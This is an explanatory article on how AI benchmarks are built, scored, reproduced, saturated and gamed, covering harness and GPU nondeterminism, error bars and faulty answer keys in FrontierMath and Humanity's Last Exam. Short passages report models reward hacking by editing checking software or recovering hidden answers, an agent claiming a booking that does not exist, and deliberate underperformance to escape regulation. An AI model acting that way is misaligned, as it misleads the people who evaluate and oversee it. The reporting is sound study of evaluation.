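# Reproducible and lasting AI benchmarks, and how they are gamed or saturated

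## What is an AI benchmark, and what makes one credible?

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule and a procedure for running AI systems on them. The tasks may be exam questions, faults in real software or levels of a video game. Researchers put many systems through the same procedure and compare the results. Developers quote the scores when they release a model, and customers use them to choose between products. The European Union's AI Act also mentions benchmarks as one way to decide which general-purpose models carry extra legal duties.

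A score is indirect evidence, because nobody can observe an ability such as "reasoning" directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) separates the ability of interest from the task that stands in for it and the metric that turns answers into a number. Its example is GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give a short answer to each problem, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the key.

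### From one question to a published score

FrontierMath, a set of original and very hard mathematics problems, is a convenient example because the research institute Epoch AI publishes the full instructions that a model receives. Each problem is one item. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the instructions let the model think aloud, run Python code and submit an answer once it is confident. The answer must be a small Python function that takes no input and returns the result, often a whole number.

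A harness is the software that sets a model's prompt, tools, memory and limits. Epoch AI's harness stops any calculation after 30 seconds and keeps no variables from one calculation to the next. Once a model has read and written a total of 660,000 tokens (fragments of text), the harness forces it to submit an answer. It ends the session at a million tokens, whether or not the model has answered. A model that needed slightly higher limits gets no credit, so the score depends on both the model and the harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same point about agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps.

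A benchmark also needs a grader to score the answers. FrontierMath uses a program that gives one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong or missing one. Other benchmarks use a second language model with written criteria, or human judges. Programs are cheap to run and consistent, but they can reject a good answer that nobody foresaw. In a simulated airline task that Anthropic describes, its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy that gave the customer a better result, and the grader marked the attempt as a failure. What the grader inspects also matters, because an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

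The points are then averaged. FrontierMath's main set has 295 problems, ten of them public, and Epoch AI normally reports results on the other 285, so one problem moves the score by about a third of a percentage point. Since a model's output varies from run to run, testers often make several attempts per item, and the rule for combining them strongly affects the result. For example, an agent that succeeds in 75% of independent attempts will succeed at least once in three tries 98% of the time, but will succeed on all three only 42% of the time.

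Finally, someone publishes the average on a leaderboard beside the scores of other systems. The comparison is sound only if the earlier steps were the same for every system. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* traces differences in scores both to how the test is set up and to how testers access the model, for example which company's servers they use.

### Public, semi-private and private questions

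The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI series of puzzle and game benchmarks, divides its items into sets according to who can see them. Anyone may download the public set and practise on it. ARC Prize uses the semi-private set to test commercial models, and it has to send out the questions because these models run on their owners' computers. It requires each company to agree not to retain any of the data, but acknowledges that some could leak over time. ARC Prize scores entries to its prize competition on the private set, which only a few trusted parties can access.

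Other organisations use "private" more loosely. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of problems that the public cannot see. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is stricter in its 2026 evaluation programme, which tests models on data that they have had no chance to see in advance, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. A drawback of secrecy is that outsiders cannot find mistakes in questions they cannot read.

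### Five requirements

A credible score has to meet five independent requirements. Few benchmarks fully meet even four of them, so each example below may have other faults, but its main fault at the time was the one described.

A credible benchmark must be reproducible, meaning that others who repeat the test get the same score within a stated margin. Terminal-Bench 2.0, which gives AI agents technical tasks to do on a computer, falls short of this standard. Anthropic found that a strict memory limit can kill a run that would otherwise have succeeded. But when Epoch AI reran GPQA, a test of expert-level science questions, its results closely matched the scores that most developers had reported for their own models.

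A credible benchmark needs a correct answer key. FrontierMath's original version had hard, unpublished problems and an automatic grader, yet in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 of its 350 problems and removed 12 more. Questions can also contain mistakes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that one public problem was misstated and that several models had correctly solved it as written.

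A benchmark's test items must be new to the models it tests. Contamination occurs when test items, or close copies of them, appear in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) counts translations, paraphrases and blog posts that discuss a question as contamination, and a developer can collect all of these from the web without noticing. GSM8K had simple questions and a clear answer key, but *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) recounts that when researchers wrote a fresh set in the same style in 2024, some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new questions.

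The score must measure the ability that the benchmark is named for. Psychologists call this construct validity, a concept they developed for traits, such as personality, that cannot be measured directly. The AIME, an American school mathematics contest, has clear answers, but its writers choose numbers that suit pupils without calculators. Bean and colleagues point out that a high score therefore does not predict how a model will handle larger numbers. Construct validity is the hardest requirement to check, because a test can run without errors and still measure the wrong thing. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 53% came with at least some evidence of construct validity.

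Lastly, the test must still separate the best systems. A benchmark is saturated when it no longer reliably does so. HumanEval, which grades short programs by running them, is easy to repeat, but the leading models now get nearly identical scores on it. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 benchmarks, adds a second condition for saturation, which is that the leaders must also be near the highest score the test seems to allow. If they bunch together far below that ceiling, the paper calls this stagnation, which a new kind of model may end. A benchmark is not necessarily saturated when models reach the human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same items, because two models can both beat people and still differ clearly from each other.

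Benchmarks saturate gradually. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simple model of FrontierMath's hardest tier and the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. In the model, a score of 50% on that tier places a system at about 162 on the index, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% places it at 176, give or take 4. The exact figures depend on rough assumptions, but in general the margin widens near the top of a test because large differences in ability there change the score very little.

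### Shorter lifetimes

Benchmarks used to last longer. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs from 2009, drove work on image recognition for years before most new models came close to its ceiling. MMLU, a set of thousands of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects, appeared at the start of the 2020s and became the central test for language models. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes it as the dominant general benchmark through 2023, until leading models consistently passed 90%. Harder exams soon followed, with MMLU-Pro and GPQA in 2024 and then Humanity's Last Exam in 2025, which includes only questions that every model tested during its creation had failed.

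Benchmarks also began to cover agents. SWE-bench Verified measures whether a system can fix real faults in Python software, and checks each repair by running the project's tests. Anthropic reports that models' scores on it rose from 40% to above 80% in one year. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Epoch AI's podcast discussion *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* gives a shorter estimate of months for most benchmarks and a year or two for the very good ones.

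### Too easy, or gamed?

A high score can mean that models have mastered the task. Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation is then good news, and the remedy is a harder test. A high score can also result from gaming, which is raising a score without improving the ability being measured. For example, a developer might train a model on the test questions, or tune a system to quirks of the question format that have no use elsewhere.

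Models sometimes exploit a flaw in the scoring to get credit without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of engineering work, counts editing the checking software and recovering hidden answers as examples. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes a badly chosen scoring rule, which rewards the wrong behaviour even when everything works, from a badly sealed environment, in which a bug lets the model bypass the challenge. The rule has to be replaced and the bug repaired, though the paper describes the boundary between the two problems as fuzzy.

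The natural way to tell an easy test from a gamed one is to give the same systems new questions, because only real skill should carry over. Figures in ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* seem to show both cases. An entry by Ryan Greenblatt scored 42% on public puzzles and 43% on semi-private ones, while icecuber, a past competition winner, fell from 39% to 17%. Icecuber looks like a system fitted to the public puzzles, but part of its drop must come from difficulty, because ARC Prize now states that the public puzzles in this first version of ARC-AGI are easier. GPT-4o, which ARC Prize ran as a plain baseline, also fell, from 9% to 5%. The comparison isolates gaming only when the old and new questions are equally hard.

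Fresh questions also don't reveal most reward hacking, because a model that can edit the checking software will pass new questions as easily as old ones. To catch it, someone has to read the record of what the model did. The OWE-Bench reviewers counted an exploit only when the model's own commands showed its purpose, and they checked each finding by hand.

Both explanations can hold for one benchmark. SWE-bench Verified measures useful work, and models did get better at it. But Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's findings that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the software projects in the benchmark, and that some of its tests rejected repairs that worked.

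### Who relies on the scores

Developers can use an imperfect benchmark because they mostly want to know whether their latest change broke something. El Filali and Bedar (2026) argue in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that, for this purpose, the level of a score matters less than how it changes. A sudden 20-point drop on MMLU is a useful warning even though MMLU can no longer rank the leading models. Buyers do need that ranking, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* includes procurement specialists among the people its draft guidance should help. Forecasters also need a scale that keeps its meaning over years, and Sarma and colleagues list benchmarks that resist saturation and gaming among the things their field lacks.

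Regulators have the strictest needs. A legal duty has to apply equally to equally capable models, whichever company made them and whenever they were tested. If the result depends on a memory setting, or the test no longer separates models by ability, the duty applies arbitrarily. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible.

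In slides for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) write that benchmarks drive high-stakes governance decisions, but neither of their examples, Article 51 of the EU AI Act and "AISI Inspect", quite fits. Inspect is software from the UK's AI Security Institute for running evaluations, and Epoch AI uses it for its own tests. It supplies evidence but doesn't make decisions. Article 51 sets out when a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk", and it allows benchmarks as evidence of high-impact capabilities. But the text in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, current to 27 July 2026, names no benchmark. Its only numerical test is computing power. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission can supplement the benchmarks as technology changes, and according to AI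 Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, they should be strong predictors of capability and risk.

In a study for the Commission, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) propose a rule that combines scores from a basket of tests and compares the total with that of a reference model. They used GPT-4o as an illustrative reference and included HumanEval in their suggested basket. Companies usually want high scores, but under this rule a company may prefer to score low and escape the duty, so the authors propose safeguards against deliberate underperformance. A saturated test can still show that a model is above GPT-4o's level. However, the Act defines high-impact capabilities by the most advanced models of the day, so the reference has to rise, and eventually it reaches the range where the tests in the basket no longer distinguish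 between models. The authors recommend revising the whole arrangement every six months.

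## Does the same test give the same score twice?

The same test usually doesn't give exactly the same score twice. When one team ran the same coding agents ten times without changing anything, each agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Leaderboards and legal thresholds can still work with that much variation if the people using them know about it and ignore smaller gaps. Scores differ more when two teams set up what they believe is the same test in different ways.

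### Chance in the model's answers

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At zero, the software always picks the most likely one. At ordinary temperatures, a model may solve a borderline item in one run and miss it in the next.

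Chance matters most for agents, because an early choice affects everything after it. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts to fix the 500 software faults in SWE-bench Verified, using three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings. In one configuration, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks on average. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. Scores on a single task can vary more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one agent's three runs at the same task scored between 0 and 0.679 out of 1, although the testers had reset the software to the same state each time.

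Setting the temperature to zero can reduce variation between runs, but it also changes the behaviour under test. In one harness, it lowered DeepSWE-preview's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, also gives a statistical reason against it. If a model has a 60% chance of answering one true-or-false question correctly and a 40% chance on another, at temperature zero it will always get the first right and the second wrong. Because each question is then either always right or always wrong, the score depends more on which questions happen to be in the benchmark.

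Setting the temperature to zero does not stop the variation either. In ten runs at that setting in one harness, the model Qwen3-32B scored from 19.8% to 25.2%.

### Why outputs differ even at temperature zero

Computers store fractions with a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts 10^20 from 10^20 first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

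*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, explains how other people's requests change that order. A server processes requests that arrive together as a batch. When the batch is large, each core of the graphics processor (GPU) can add up a whole row of numbers by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum into pieces, share them among the cores and combine the partial totals. The same question can therefore produce slightly different numbers at busy and quiet times.

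Usually this has no visible effect. But when two candidate tokens are almost tied, the last digits decide which one the model writes. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The model then continues from whichever word it has written, so the two answers diverge.

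Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The company then replaced the relevant GPU programs with "batch-invariant" versions, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a separate speed test, the improved batch-invariant version took 42 seconds for a job that normally takes 26.

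From a user's point of view, the source of variation is the load from other users. The experiment also contradicted a common explanation, given by Yuan and colleagues, that results vary because parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines points out that a GPU repeating one matrix multiplication a thousand times gives exactly the same result each time.

Such differences can move a benchmark score. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. With numbers in BF16, a common 16-bit format, one reasoning model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the 12 set-ups. AIME has only 30 problems, which accounts for much of that spread. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. With 32-bit numbers, its standard deviation on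 AIME was zero.

A slight difference in wording can lead an agent to a different result. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero on a bug in the web framework Django. The first 93 tokens were identical, but then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and later put its new code in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory, looked at the code more carefully and fixed the bug.

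Serving software has begun to offer a remedy. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes batch-invariant programs in SGLang, a widely used open-source server. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that these programs still give different results on different kinds of GPU. The paper's system, ReproFuse, restricts the arithmetic to operations with standard rounding, so that results match to the last bit across GPU designs. But testers who can reach a model only through a company's servers can't choose the arithmetic it uses.

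### Prompts, answer extraction and harnesses

Two teams rarely give a model the same instructions. Epoch AI compared four software libraries that run GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. Each library words the prompt differently, and the default temperatures range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Repeated runs of a single set-up varied by about as much, so the experiment can't distinguish the effect of wording from chance. However, El Filali and Bedar warn that some models do much worse when a tester leaves out the formatting markers that surrounded messages in their training.

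Next, a program has to find the answer in the model's text. On multiple-choice tests it usually looks for a pattern, such as a last line that reads "Answer: C", and can miss a correct letter written another way. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found a subtler case in AssistantBench, a test of web research. The benchmark's instructions were to return a blank answer if the agent could not find the information, but the harness's instructions were to return an answer and set a marker to "false". Some models explained why they were abstaining and lost marks because the grader treated the explanation as their answer.

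The harness has a larger effect. Epoch AI reports that changing only the harness on SWE-bench Verified moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model, by up to 15. The interface for sending requests can also matter. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service test between its own interface and the standard one that most providers imitate.

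Kapoor and colleagues built a common harness and used it for 21,730 runs of nine models on nine agent benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. Before that, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of those models in the same harness. The team also found that a harness designed for a particular benchmark did better than a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research, and in 11 of 12 on a short version of SWE-bench Verified.

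### Memory, time and missing items

An agent's score can also depend on the computer it runs on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six settings that differed only in computing resources, from strict enforcement of the recommended memory and processor limits to no limits. The share of tasks that failed because of infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the score rose by 6 points.

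Giving agents up to three times the recommended resources changed the score by no more than the noise, because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. With still more resources, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, so the extra memory was helping agents solve tasks. In one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of software packages and, under a tight limit, run out of memory before writing any code of their own. A model that programs the mathematics from scratch can succeed under the same limit. Strict limits favor models that use few resources and loose ones favor heavy use of tools, and both are reasonable things to test.

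The size of the effect depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems, five times the usual memory added only 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly, but it did not measure this. It advises doubting leads of less than 3 points on such leaderboards unless the set-ups are known to match.

Sometimes a score covers only part of the test. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI reported results for its o3 and o4-mini models on 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, because it had trouble running the rest. A model's score on the full set could vary by up to 4.6 percentage points, depending on how many of the other 23 problems it would have solved.

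### Models that change or disappear

Many models run only on a company's servers, so the tester cannot see which model is running under a name. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) without notice. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, could by default return answers from versions of the same model compressed to different degrees. An OpenAI update removed a setting for two of its models and broke several harnesses.

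Epoch AI tested open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers and found that every model's score varied by provider. Some providers cut answers short or refused requests when traffic was heavy. The reasoning effort setting did not pass correctly from OpenRouter to Amazon's service, so gpt-oss performed the same at low, medium and high effort. Such faults affected new models more than established ones, which is a problem because people most want independent scores when a model is first released.

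Once a company withdraws a hosted model, outsiders cannot run it again. They can only re-examine its saved answers, if somebody published them. Kapoor and colleagues released the complete logs of their runs so that others could do this.

### How large the error bar should be

Even a model that answered every question the same way each time would have an uncertain score, because the authors could have written other, equally good questions. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

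√(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), is the typical distance between the measured score and the score the model would get on an endless supply of similar questions. Here p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For a model that gets 90% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, p(1 − p) is 0.09. Dividing by 198 and taking the square root gives 0.021, or 2.1 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or about 4.2 points, from roughly 86% to 94%. Halving the interval would take four times as many questions.

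Repeating each question makes a score more precise, but only up to a point. Miller, who works at Anthropic and brought these methods from ordinary statistics to language-model tests, splits the variance (the square of the standard error) into a part from the choice of questions and a part from chance in the answers. Repeated attempts shrink only the part due to chance. In an example where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, two attempts per question cut the total variance by a third compared with one, and four cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds.

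Error bars on benchmark scores often leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) criticises Terminal-Bench for basing its intervals only on repeated runs of the same tasks. A coding benchmark is meant to predict performance on other code, so its intervals should also reflect the choice of tasks. Repeated runs would be enough if the aim were to know the answers to those particular questions, as in a driving test with published questions.

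### Comparing two models item by item

Most readers want to know which of two models is better, and the answers to individual questions are more useful for this than the totals. Suppose model A gets 178 of the 198 questions right and model B gets 168, a gap of 5.1 points. If the models had taken separate sets of questions, the variance of the gap would be the sum of the variances of the two scores, and its standard error would be 3.3 points. The 95% interval would extend 6.5 points each way, so A's lead could easily be luck.

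Now suppose that they took the same questions and that both were right or both wrong on 180 of them. On the other 18, only A was right 14 times and only B was right 4 times. The standard error of the item-by-item differences is just 2.1 points, the interval extends about 4 points each way, and A's lead is larger than chance would normally produce. In general,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

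The covariance Cov(A, B) is positive when the two models tend to do worse on the same questions. Pairing their answers by question removes that shared difficulty from the comparison.

Wang, a researcher at Meta, has since measured how much this helps across more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many benchmarks, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score, as in the example above. Wang also found that chance in the answers usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions, so averaging several answers per question reduces the noise a lot. On HumanEval's 164 problems, two models near 50% must differ by 11 points to count as different when an analyst treats their scores separately. Pairing lowers that threshold to 8 points, and adding averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

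Related questions increase a score's standard error. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may miss several questions at once. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller calculated a standard error on DROP of 0.44 points when treating every question as independent and 1.34 points when allowing for the shared passages. On MGSM, which asks each of its 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, allowing for the repeated problems raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

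These methods show how much testing a claim requires. Miller estimates that, under plausible assumptions, a benchmark needs about 1,000 independent questions to detect a 3-point difference four times out of five. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 runs per agent, and a 1-point gain takes 36. These run counts account only for chance variation between runs on the same 500 faults, so 36 runs could establish a 1-point lead on those faults but not show that it would hold on others.

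Agent tests often have far fewer items, and Terminal-Bench has under 100. Even if the tasks are very hard, a small set gives a wide error bar once models solve some and fail others, because their results then vary much as they do on an easier test. One defence of small sets is that nobody solves a very hard task by guessing, so each success is strong evidence. Wang accepts this for a famous open problem, where a single solution is enough.

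### Three ways to repeat a test

"Reproducible" can refer to any of three checks. Someone can re-run the original code on the same model and expect nearly the same outputs, which confirms what the code does, including any bugs. An independent team can rebuild the test from its description and expect the same score within the stated margin. Or researchers can write new items of the same kind and check whether the models rank in the same order. El Filali and Bedar conclude from ImageNet's history that individual scores fluctuate, and that rankings that stay stable across many tests are the more reliable signal.

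| Kind of repetition | What should match | What the original report must state |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running the same code | The outputs, or nearly all of them | Exact model, harness and benchmark versions; full prompts; temperature and random seed; serving software, number format, GPU type and count, and batch settings |
| Repeating the test independently | The score, within a stated margin | Prompts, tools and sampling settings; limits on tokens, time and memory, and how the harness enforces them; provider and test dates; rules for extracting and grading answers; attempts per item; treatment of crashes and missing items; standard error |
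| Testing with new items | The order of the models | How the authors wrote and selected the items; their number, difficulty and any grouping; each model's result on every item; paired differences with their standard errors |

Harnesses can enforce the same memory limit differently. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommended an amount of memory for each task, but the service behind its official leaderboard let agents exceed that amount briefly, while Anthropic's system stopped them immediately. Anthropic therefore recommends that benchmarks specify both a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the system stops the task.

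Reporting standards are still developing. In its call for comments on draft guidance, open until March 2026, NIST wrote that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a best-practice document that mostly covers tests simpler than those for agents. Much of it applies to agents too, but it refers readers to other guidance for harness design and the set-up of the agent's computer.

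### A common harness or the developer's best?

Some developers object that a standard harness is unfair to a model built for a different one, and results from Bjarnason and colleagues support them. In a minimal harness that none of the models had seen in training, the open model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of SWE-bench Verified and DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4%. In R2E-Gym, the harness DeepSWE-preview had trained with, Devstral-2 solved 34.9% and DeepSWE-preview 34.4%. The gap shrank from 32 points to half a point, mainly because Devstral-2 did much worse in R2E-Gym.

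A common harness measures how well different models work with one set of tools and instructions. If everything else also matches, the differences in score come from the models, but their ranking may change with other tools. A developer's best harness measures what the whole product can do, which is more useful to a buyer, or to a regulator who wants to know the most a system can achieve. It is less useful for comparing models, because the score also reflects the developer's engineering and how much the developer tuned the harness to the benchmark. Costs can also differ greatly between combinations of model and harness. On Online Mind2Web, a test of website use, Kapoor and colleagues paid $1,577 to run one combination and $171 to run another, and the scores were two points apart.

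Both kinds of score are legitimate if they are clearly labelled, and a lack of agreement on this also contributed to a dispute over the ARC-AGI-3 games. Testers who can afford it can run every model in more than one harness. Kapoor and colleagues did so on Online Mind2Web and found that Claude models scored higher with BrowserUse while OpenAI's models scored higher with SeeAct, so using either harness alone would have favoured one company's models.

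## Are the answer keys right, and who checks them?

A test can give the same score every time and still mark correct answers wrong. In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse concluded that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam. In June 2026, Epoch AI reported errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. Experts had reviewed both benchmarks before their release.

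### What a wrong key does to a score

A good answer can be marked wrong for three reasons. The answer key may be wrong, the question may be ambiguous and the model may answer a reading the author didn't intend, or the grader may reject a valid solution. For example, some tests in SWE-bench Verified require a function name that the task never mentions, according to Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is 'contaminated' by broken tests* (2026). AI graders make mistakes too. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, people checked cases where two AI graders disagreed and found that the benchmark's own grader was wrong in 96.4% of them.

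Suppose that a share e of the keys is wrong. If a model correctly answers a share a of the sound questions, and matches the wrong key on a share m of the faulty ones, its score is

S = (1 − e)a + em.

A model that is always right has a = 1 and m = 0, so it scores 1 − e, or 94% if 6% of the keys are wrong. Suppose a test has 100 questions, six of them with wrong keys. Model A answers 99 questions correctly, including those six, and scores 93%. Model B answers only 89 correctly, all with sound keys, but gives the same wrong answer as the key on all six, and scores 95%.

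Although B is ten points worse than A, it scores two points higher. This is the extreme case, but any model that scores above 94% on such a test must have matched at least one error in the answer key.

A model may match a wrong key because it shares a common misconception, because it guesses, or because the key was in its training data. FrontierMath's answers are mostly large numbers or complicated objects that are very hard to guess, so a wrong key there mainly lowers the highest score a model can get. This has a modest effect on scores far below that maximum. If 6% of the keys are wrong and models never match them, true scores of 40% and 60% become 37.6% and 56.4%, and the order stays the same. Near the top, a single wrong key can matter. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) gives GPT-6 Astra's score on FrontierMath's hardest tier as 97.6%. That corresponds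 to 40 of the 41 private problems, so one remaining wrong key could explain the whole shortfall.

### The FrontierMath audit

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reports that expert mathematicians reviewed every problem in the benchmark, and that a second review of a random sample found errors in about 1 in 20. It compares this to the error rate in ImageNet. According to systems-analysis.ru's *FrontierMath*, the second review covered 35 problems. Two had wrong answers, six lacked necessary assumptions and two were too easy to guess. The 1-in-20 estimate therefore seems to count only the wrong answers. Counting the problems with missing assumptions as errors too would raise it to as much as 23%.

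In October 2025, Epoch AI still thought that few FrontierMath problems had errors. Its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) counted a problem as erroneous if its statement had a fatal ambiguity or if its answer key or checking program was faulty. Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed 10% to be cautious. At least one model had solved 57% of the problems in Tiers 1–3, the main set, and Epoch AI estimated that this share would stay below 70% however many more attempts the models made. It attributed 10 of the remaining 30 percentage points to errors and 20 to difficulty.

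The audit later found faults in 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers, so only 57% were sound. The two figures of 57% may match by coincidence, since a model can sometimes guess the intended meaning of a misstated problem. But errors in the key probably explain much of what looked like a limit of the models.

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a thorough human review would follow. The final count was higher, at 147 of the original 350 problems. *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, by the commentator abvx, lists lost minus signs, off-by-one answers and correct solutions wrongly transferred into the checking program. GPT-5.5 reportedly found many of the errors.

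Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all models scored higher on the corrected version and that their ranking stayed similar. This would be expected if the errors had lowered each model's score roughly in proportion to its ability.

The size of the rise is harder to explain. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's compilation of results from several sources, lists GPT-5.5 at about 35% on the old Tier 4 (17 of 48 private problems) and 72.5% on the new one (about 30 of 41). If the model had failed all seven of the problems that were removed, their removal alone would lift its score from 35% to 41%. Epoch AI repaired 12 problems in this tier, so the repairs can explain the rest of the rise only if GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of them. Chance or different test settings may also have contributed.

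An audit that relies on AI models can miss errors in the answer key, because people recheck an answer when a model disagrees with it but have no reason to when the model makes the same mistake as the key's author. Corrections found this way tend to raise scores, especially for the model that did the flagging. Human reviewers can dismiss false alarms, but to find the errors that no model flagged, they would also have to check a sample of the answers marked correct.

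### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presented a benchmark of 2,500 questions, organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the company Scale AI. Hundreds of outside contributors wrote the questions. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, tried its agents on the chemistry and biology questions and noticed mistakes. It then had one of the agents and independent specialists check the answers to all 321 text-only questions in those subjects against published research.

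According to the summary in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. A contradicted answer may still be right, because papers can be wrong, but some of the questions were plainly poor. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* (Metacelsus) cites a question about which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The official answer is oganesson, of which laboratories have made only a few atoms.

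Ríos traces the errors to the organisers' decision to keep only questions that leading models failed. If a question's key is wrong, a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong, so the question passes the filter. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have wrong keys and models can solve 90% of the sound ones. Out of 100 submissions, the filter keeps 9.5 sound questions and all 5 faulty ones, so the error rate rises from 5% to 34%. Filtering with better models would raise it further. Careful review could have caught the errors, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully.

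The organisers seem to have reached a lower estimate. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* quotes a passage, apparently theirs, reporting that experts disagreed with 18% of the answers in a health-focused subset, or 25% under a counting rule closer to FutureHouse's. The dispute is therefore partly about how much disagreement it takes to call an answer wrong.

FutureHouse released a smaller set of vetted questions. Other researchers later reviewed the whole exam, confirming 668 questions, revising 1,143 and listing 689, more than a quarter of the exam, as uncertain. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average after the revision, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions that had contained errors.

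### Who pays, who sees the questions and who runs the test

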